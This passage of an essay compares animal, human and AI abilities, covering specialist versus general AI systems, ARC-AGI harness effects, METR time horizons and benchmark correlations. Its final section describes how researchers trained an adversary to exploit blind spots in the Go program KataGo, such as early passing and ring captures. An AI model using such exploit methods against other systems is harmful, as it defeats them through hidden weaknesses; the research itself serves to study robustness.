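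Much of the evidence is that other animals can do things said to be uniquely human, but only up to a point. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching others, but only children of three and four learned the three-stage solution. Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool, more than any other nonhuman species, but rarely use one tool to make another. Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can see that two pairs of things are related in the same way, such as a dog and a doghouse, and a bird and a birdhouse. People have limits too. Most struggle with the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although it has only two levels of nested clauses.

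Bräuer and colleagues argue that skills such as using tools, cooperating and following a pointing finger evolved separately, under different pressures, and that an animal can be outstanding at one and poor at another. Dogs follow a human's pointing finger to hidden food. Most apes tested don't do so reliably unless they have had a lot of experience with people. This makes sense because wild chimpanzees compete for food and have little reason to expect anybody to point to it. Some birds match apes on several tasks. Scrub jays, for instance, hide food, steal from one another's stores and protect their own from theft.

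The two views lead to different predictions about how species rank across tasks. If species differed in only one capacity, a species that beat another at one mental task should beat it at nearly all of them. If each species had its own bundle of skills, the rankings would often reverse from one task to another. Dogs, for example, beat apes at following pointing gestures, but apes beat dogs at using tools. Ayumu's results seemed to show a reversal between chimpanzees and people, but it disappeared when people practised. The rats' results with stripes may be a small reversal.

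The two papers are also partly about different things. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory is about the gap between people and other primates, while Bräuer and colleagues also describe dogs, crows, elephants and fish. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that species have specialisations, and say that these rule out a single definition of intelligence for all species. A species could have both a large general capacity and a few special skills.

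Both arguments have gaps. The capacity theory is hard to refute with a single task, because an ape's partial success counts in its favour and total failure could mean only that the ape's capacity was too small. Independent measures of capacity would give a firmer test, and Cantlon and Piantadosi point to evidence that the number of neurons in the cortex predicts how well species control impulses and judge quantities. Bräuer and colleagues choose striking examples, but showing that skills come in separate bundles would require giving many species the same large set of tests and seeing how often the species' rankings change from one test to another.

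### Tasks that people design

People have to design any tests that compare animals with people. In *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (2021), the psychologist Thomas Zentall discusses Euan Macphail's suggestion that all vertebrates may have comparable intellectual abilities once researchers correct for differences in their senses, movements and motivation. Zentall's own tests with pigeons found either the ability he was looking for or the same biases that people have. Macphail's hypothesis is a useful challenge, but failure can never quite refute it, because a pigeon that fails a hundred versions of a test might still pass a better one.

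Good results can also be misleading. *Underestimating the rat's intelligence* (1996) reports that rats are good at finding loopholes that a test's designers overlooked, so a correct answer does not prove that the rat solved the problem in the intended way. A test that is too easy also hides real differences. Read and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 90 data sets on 25 species, from bees to primates, in which nearly every species did almost perfectly when its memory was tested without a delay.

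For these reasons, a count of the tasks on which people beat animals is weak evidence about the whole range of possible tasks. Researchers can only test abilities they have thought of, and they may prefer to publish a rat's surprising win rather than its expected loss. Bräuer and colleagues want more experiments on skills that matter to the animal itself, including skills that people lack. Such experiments would make the sample of tasks less lopsided, but people would still be choosing the tasks.

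The bias matters much less if the question is about tasks that people care about, because people are then the right ones to choose the tasks. In that case, the animal experiments are weak evidence that human thinking has important blind spots. People don't need to put eight numerals in order after seeing them for a fifth of a second, and they can learn the better choice in the Monty Hall problem in a minute.

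Animals compare better with people when the comparison accounts for resources such as brain size and practice. A rat's brain weighs about two grams and a person's about 1,350, yet the rats in Vermaercke's experiment did as well as people on one version of the stripes task and better on the other. People needed a lot of practice to match the chimpanzee Ayumu.

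## General and specialist AI systems compared

The main argument for specialists is that resources are limited, so a system that devotes all its resources to one task should do it better than a system that spreads the same resources over many. Goldfeder and colleagues also draw support from ecology, where an organism that becomes better suited to one niche often becomes worse suited to others. They cite Forister and colleagues, who wrote in 2012 that a generalist has traits for several environments but never the best combination for any of them.

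A caterpillar that eats only one plant needs defences against only that plant's poisons, far fewer than one that eats twenty plants needs. But the specialist starves if its plant dies out, so specialising isn't always better.

Neural networks have a similar problem called negative transfer, in which tasks compete for limited capacity and learning one makes the network worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its designers chose its structure and training for that one problem.

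### When it helps to learn two tasks together

The counterargument is that tasks share structure, so practice at one can improve another. Suppose an hour spent studying Spanish is also worth *s* hours of Italian, and vice versa. Someone who spends 50 hours on each then has the equivalent of 50 + 50*s* hours in each language. The table compares this person with two people who study one language each for 50 hours, and with someone who spends all 100 hours on Spanish.

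| Value of *s* | Two people, one language each | One person, both languages | 100 hours of Spanish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

One person who studies both Spanish and Italian does better than two people who each study one language for half the time if *s* is above zero, and worse if *s* is negative, for example because Italian words keep slipping into the person's Spanish. The full-time student of Spanish is still best at Spanish unless *s* reaches 1.

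The result changes if useful material runs out. If only 60 hours' worth of Spanish lessons exist, the full-time student stops at 60 and falls behind the person who studies both languages if *s* is above 0.2. AI developers are often in this position, because they have far more general text than specialist data such as medical records. The resource argument is therefore strongest where a specialist has plenty of its own data, as when a chess program can generate games by playing against itself.

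### A programming contest

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist system with a more general successor. The specialist, o1-ioi, was built from o1, a general language model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI prepared it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with extra training on programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing answers. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The procedure ran them on test inputs, grouped those with matching outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

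The later model o3 had no such procedure. For the Olympiad problems, the engineers had it write 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Olympiad score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

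The specialist reached the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points only when the engineers let it make 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. o3 had also learned some of the engineers' methods in training, and it often wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

The general model, o3, clearly won, but OpenAI used much more computing power to train it than to train o1, and the version that attempted the Olympiad problems had more recent training data. Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. A fair test of the resource argument would give o3 the same extra training and procedure as the specialised o1, then compare it with ordinary o3.

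Goldfeder and colleagues accept that engineers will need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but they think a protein-folding system will still benefit from working only on proteins. OpenAI's result supports the first point, because o3 did not need the engineers' procedure, but it provides little evidence about the second.

Such procedures still help some general models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad.

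### Chess

Specialist systems are still far ahead in chess. The table combines ratings from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), *LLM CHESS* (2025) and a hobbyist's website, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*.

| System | Type | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Chess engine | 3652 | *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* |
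| Leela Chess Zero | Chess engine | 3444 | *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* |
| Llama trained on chess | Language-model design, chess training | 2630 | *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium setting | General model | 1864 | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* |
| o3, low setting | General model | 758 | *LLM CHESS* |

These ratings come from different opponents and scales, and Astra's rests on only 14 games, so small differences between them are not meaningful. But the gap between Astra and Stockfish is large. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to score about ten times as many points. Even if the true gap were only 1,500 points, Astra would be expected to score about one point in 5,600 games.

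The Llama result supports the resource argument. Llama is an ordinary language model design, but when researchers trained it on chess, it reached a much higher rating than the general models. The difference seems to come mostly from training rather than design.

In mathematics, the strongest evidence covers only a general model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. A specialist could beat that score by at most two percentage points, but it might match it for less money.

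### Medicine

Studies of medical AI conflict on whether general or specialist systems are better. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with tools made for doctors, including OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini answered 97.4 per cent of US medical licensing questions correctly, against 89.6 per cent for OpenEvidence. In realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0 per cent and OpenEvidence 62.6 per cent. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the paper's first version wrote that fundamental flaws undermined its conclusions.

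Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without telling them which system had written each answer. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

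OpenEvidence conducted the survey, and only 1.2 per cent of the doctors it emailed completed it. The 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. Feng and colleagues point out that a study in which general models did better took its questions from an organisation's copy of ChatGPT and used 12 graders from one institution. In each case, the type of system that did better was the one whose users had supplied the questions. OpenEvidence also did better on a separate, public set of questions, but by a smaller margin.

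In a third comparison, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, doctors at several centres rated answers without knowing their source and preferred those from ChatGPT-5 Thinking to those from two specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. These comparisons do not show whether patients do better with either type of system. The journalist Simon Spichak reports that independent evaluations and data on patients are lacking.

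Comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from makes it easier to see what specialisation adds. *Medmarks* (2026) made this comparison and found that medical training improved results on most of its tests. But a large general model can still beat a small specialist. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 per cent, well ahead of every medical model. MedGemma 27B, a small medical model, scored 5.9 per cent, close to the 6.4 per cent of the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The case for specialists is therefore stronger when resources are equal than when doctors can use the best system available.

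Specialist systems are not always more efficient either. Microsoft researchers reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, beat the medical model Med-PaLM 2 with about a tenth as many calls to the model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which systems built for clinical work were slightly more accurate than ordinary language models but, in some settings, used more than ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and took more than twice as long.

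### When a general model uses a specialist

A general model doesn't have to be good at chess if it can use a chess engine. Queen, a model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, contains a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The network evaluates the board, and a language model turns this evaluation into a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen is rated 2697 and the network alone is rated 2987. Without the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

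Queen would be expected to score only about 16 per cent of the points in a match against its own chess network. The network plays better, but Queen can explain its moves in words, so neither is better in every respect.

I think Queen counts as one system, since a user gives it a position and gets back a move. The rating of 514 doesn't refute this, because Magnus Carlsen would also play badly without the part of his brain that processes vision. The rating does show that Queen's strength at chess comes from the engine. A system that relies on borrowed engines will play well only at games for which somebody has already built one. But if a general model wrote a strong engine itself, as o3 wrote its own checking programs, the skill would come from the general model.

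The boundary we choose should apply to both sides. If an AI model is allowed to use Stockfish, a person should be too. They would then play about equally well, and a contest between them would mostly test whether each copied the engine's moves correctly.

Using a specialist can also save a lot of money. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. If it produced 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a chess move, the move would cost 50 cents. Passing the position to a chess engine, which would find a better move, might take 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. That would cost two cents, plus a tiny amount for running the engine.

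### Separating generality from capability

A system that does many easy things can have the same average score as one that does a few hard things. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues proposed what they described as the first measure of an individual's generality that is separate from its capability. The measure requires a scale of task difficulty. They plot the share of tasks the individual solves at each level, and the area under this curve is its capability.

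Generality is one divided by the spread, where spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the tasks solved − capability)). A system is therefore most general when it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing above it. Generality is also rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Here are four imaginary systems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

| Tasks solved | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Rescaled generality |
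|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All up to difficulty 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 per cent at every difficulty | 4 | 5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Only those from 6 to 10 | 4 | 8 | 6.9 | −1 |

Three of these systems have the same capability, but their generality ranges from the lowest possible value to the highest. If two systems are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, and so dominates it. A system can therefore have a characteristic weakness compared with a less capable rival only if at least one of them is not perfectly general.

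Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried the measure on people, animals and machines. In one test, people and programs had to work out patterns in series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the type they were built for but failed easy ones of other types. In nearly all the tests, more capable individuals were not less general.

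How specialised a system looks depends on the scale of difficulty, and different tasks are hard for people and for machines. A system that plays superb chess but cannot fold laundry looks very specialised on a scale based on human effort, and less so on one based on how much computation each task takes.

For agents built on language models, *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes a different measure that needs no scale of difficulty. It compares an agent trained on all the tasks with agents trained on one task each, and averages the accuracy the generalist loses across the tasks. If specialists scored 90 and 80 per cent on two tasks and a generalist scored 86 and 82, the average loss would be one percentage point. A negative loss would mean that learning the tasks together helped more than dividing the training between them hurt.

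## How the strengths and weaknesses of leading AI models have shifted

Comparisons between AI systems go out of date quickly. Some weaknesses have lasted through several versions of a model, while others have disappeared within a year or turned out to result from how researchers set up the test. The ARC-AGI tests provide examples because their designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series.

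### Puzzles that people find easy

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the format of the second version. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 squares by 30, and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so nobody can memorise the answers, and the rules need only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

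Here is a made-up puzzle, simpler than the real ones. In the first pair of grids, a red square moves right until it touches a grey wall. In the second pair, a blue square stays still. In the third, the wall is at the top, and a red square moves up to it while a blue square stays still. The new grid has the wall at the bottom and two red squares in the middle. Most people would slide both squares down to the wall, although the examples also fit a rule that squares never move down.

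In May 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while human testers averaged 60 per cent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent. Smaller systems have improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25 per cent with a program that runs offline, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous winner. A model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored 35.69 per cent, about twelve times o3's score, though under different conditions.

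The average person therefore no longer has an advantage on these puzzles. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles can lose its value once developers train their models on similar material. Sol's score of 92.5 per cent shows that it can solve puzzles of this type, though not how much of the improvement carries over to other unfamiliar problems.

ARC Prize released the third version of its benchmark in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced it as the first major change of format since 2019. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the earlier grids with small video games that have no instructions. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what each control does, what the goal is and how the guards behave, and then use that knowledge on harder levels.

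The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but this does not mean that each person can solve them all quickly. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the published games.

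The best AI model scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its release. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize reported scores of both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the same unpublished games.

### The same model with a better memory

The difference came from the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. An OpenAI model writes out private reasoning before each action. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

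OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and, when the record grew too long, replaced it with a summary. With these two changes, Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Astra achieved its 99.9 per cent score with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses the same two features.

Other developers report similar gaps. The last row below comes from Strands Agents, which tested its own harness. The December figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal.

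| Model | Score with the standard harness | Score with another harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |

The second harness let the neural network use what it had already worked out. It did not teach the network anything about games, since the network is the same in both columns. The standard harness is a little like making somebody play chess by post and wiping their memory after each move, leaving them only a notebook and a list of recent moves. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

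The network still matters. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and the later model, Astra, scored 62.7. Even with its reasoning kept, Sol scored less than OpenAI's estimate for the average person. ARC Prize also defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because a future general intelligence ought to manage with notes of its own choosing. Models differ in their skill at deciding what to write down. In December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2 per cent.

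It is therefore easy to blame the wrong part of a system for a failure. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 per cent, and attributed the low scores to errors in reasoning. When OpenAI later examined Sol's attempts, it concluded that much of the confusion came from the harness. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model that keeps losing its thoughts will also reason badly.

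The comparison with people also depends on which tools each side may use. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

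At its maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 a game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts at a game. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model or raising the testers.

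### Reliability on longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how their performance changes with task length, measured by the time a human expert needs. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes.

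METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where h is the 50 per cent horizon, t is the length of the task and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. For Opus 4.6 this gives 4 = (870/63)^k, with both times in minutes, so k is about 0.53. The rest of this table follows from the same formula.

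| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |

By this estimate, the model would fail one in ten tasks that take a person 15 minutes, but complete more than a third of those that take a working week. Anyone who needs every task done correctly would have to check even the short ones.

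The exact numbers are uncertain. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its analysis cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The latest models can also do nearly all of METR's tasks, so there are few failures from which to estimate a horizon. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 of the tasks took between one and four hours, although most of the progress in 2025 was in that range. The horizon is also based on how long people take, not how often they make mistakes, so it doesn't show by itself that people are more reliable.

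According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of a set of questions correctly on all five attempts, a measure of its reliability. The questions involve tasks with real spreadsheets and reports, such as working out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The model probably gets some questions right every time and is erratic on others. If instead every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the result would require about 91 per cent accuracy on each attempt.

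Longer computer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on complete pieces of professional work that involve several programs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that the test has 108 tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. The test can be scored by partial accuracy, which gives credit for the parts of a task that the model gets right, or by binary accuracy, which counts only perfect results. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each of them 95 per cent of the time, its partial score would average 95 per cent, but it would complete only about 36 per cent of such tasks perfectly.

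Which score matters more depends on the work. A person can quickly correct one wrong date in a finished report, but a payment to the wrong account is a failure even if everything else is right. The harness matters here too, because most of the official OSWorld 2.0 results come from models that could only click and type, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* also lets a model run commands and scripts.

### Research without a set problem

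Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research whose goal is hard to specify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on either question.

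Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew which approach had worked for them, so they may have been slow to recognise a different one. But they knew the questions well, and an automatically scored test would have left out most of what they were judging.

Similar problems appear in Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model that is a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report on the model, which describes a biology exercise. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with an earlier model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. The model had become more useful for searching the literature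 and analysing data, but its judgement remained poor.

Models do better when somebody has already stated the problem precisely. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers see the past year as evidence that leading models can work through open problems once people have formalised them. The organisers' next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on inventing new ideas.

### Robots and Moravec's paradox

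In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make a computer match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but struggled to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. To explain this, now called Moravec's paradox, he argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people perceive and move without noticing how much calculation is involved. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, he argued, and people find it hard because their brains are not well adapted to it.

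The paradox still describes today's systems fairly well, because models that do research-level mathematics cannot yet replace a cleaner. But the gap is shrinking. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6 and GPT-6 Astra 29.8. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the systems built to control robots. Anthropic says it improved even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

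This suggests that some general ability carries over to controlling a body, at least in a simulation. Real objects slip, bend and break in ways that simulations reproduce imperfectly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that another system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96 per cent. If that rate applies to individual parts, the robot would fail on 40 of every 1,000. The parts and lighting in a factory also change little from day to day, which makes the work easier than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

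Another reason robots lag may be that the internet contains a vast amount of text but few records of what a hand feels as it grips a cup. If so, the weakness comes from the training data, and more data of this kind should reduce it. Moravec's explanation also allows for progress, since it implies only that physical skills need a lot of computation.

### One main dimension and a smaller one

If models' scores on different tests rose together, a single number could summarise how good each model is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how models ranked on 17 standard AI tests, or benchmarks. The median correlation between the rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

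This resembles the positive manifold in people, and it is stronger than anything in the animal studies. If all pairs of the 17 benchmarks correlated at 0.73, a single general factor would account for about 75 per cent of the differences between models. However, Epoch AI points out that correlations are higher when the models span many years, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. These invented scores show how large that effect can be.

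| Model | Mathematics | Using a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 10 | 20 |
| Older model B | 20 | 10 |
| Newer model C | 70 | 80 |
| Newer model D | 80 | 70 |

The rank correlation between mathematics and computer use over all four models is 0.6. But within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at using a computer, so the correlation would not help a buyer choose between C and D.

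Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such differences with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models, then the combination uncorrelated with the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Epoch found one large component, which reflects the tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on the others. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

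Models that score high on the second component do well on tasks that take many steps with tools, and badly on vision and mathematics. Epoch named the component after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same general score can therefore have opposite strengths, so that neither is better than the other at everything. This pattern may since have changed, because a Claude model did best among the leading models on RoboDojo, which requires a model to interpret camera images.

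Results that Hindustan Times reported in November show a similar pattern. The science score in the first column is for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2, programming | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench, business tasks | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific research | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

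On these three tests, the Claude model dominates Astra but not Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison soon became outdated. Later in November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions AI models' abilities have. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one in the same year. The blog suggests the tests may not have covered all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble sets of tests that do this for people, and AI models may need different ones.

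Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a person who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who scores 4. For the same reason, a ten-point gain on a benchmark may represent a small or a large improvement in ability. Dominance avoids this problem because it depends only on which system scores higher on each test.

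### Measuring unevenness

Researchers often call uneven performance "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model may answer one question correctly but give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, sometimes because of a small change in wording. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" includes such mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

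*GENSTRAT* (2026) measures how unevenly models perform on similar tasks by having them play newly generated strategy games. The researchers compare each model's strength in each game with that model's average, then use five features of the games to predict its performance in one game from its results in similar ones. A model's "local jaggedness" is how far these predictions miss. A model that is always bad at long games but good at short ones would not count as locally jagged, because its failures are predictable.

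Llama 3.3 70B was the most jagged of the nine models the researchers tested in April, with a jaggedness score of about 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 with about 0.17. Smaller differences are unreliable, because when the researchers split the data into random halves and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.05, which means its results hardly varied between games. It did not necessarily play well, since a model that lost every game by the same amount would also have a very low score.

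### Tasks that nobody has written down

As with the animal experiments, all these results depend on which tasks people choose. If Epoch had added ten tests of handling objects, its second component might have contrasted physical skills with everything else. A single dimension explains most scores on the 17 benchmarks, but we can infer little from that about performance on tasks unlike any of them.

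The choice of tests is biased in both directions. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, and replaces a test once models can pass it. A list of such tests will therefore always contain some human advantages, even while the total number is falling. On the other hand, developers prefer tasks that a computer can score automatically, which leaves out much of the work in which people may still be ahead. ARC Prize acknowledges that even its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

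A shopkeeper might notice that a regular customer has stopped coming, guess that she is ill and offer to deliver her groceries. No list of the shopkeeper's duties would include this, and a test that described the situation would not show whether someone would notice it unprompted.

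## Weaknesses found by deliberate search in superhuman Go programs

A rare failure barely affects an average score. Suppose a Go program misjudges one shape on the board, and the shape turns up in one ordinary game in 10,000. The program's record over 10,000 games will look almost perfect, but an opponent who knows about the shape and can create it will win every time.

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more the best opponent for that player can win against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But if someone finds an opponent that regularly beats a program, that opponent's results give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

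In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu created, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program searches ahead through likely continuations.

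### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This "adversary" started with random moves and played against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. It played early, weak versions first and stronger ones as it improved. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

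The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by reaching positions in which KataGo would pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed too and won on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

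This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A later estimate, which assumes that KataGo's training took more, is 10 per cent. The adversary's smaller training budget and its losses to amateurs suggest that it beats KataGo by exploiting a weakness, not by being better at Go overall.

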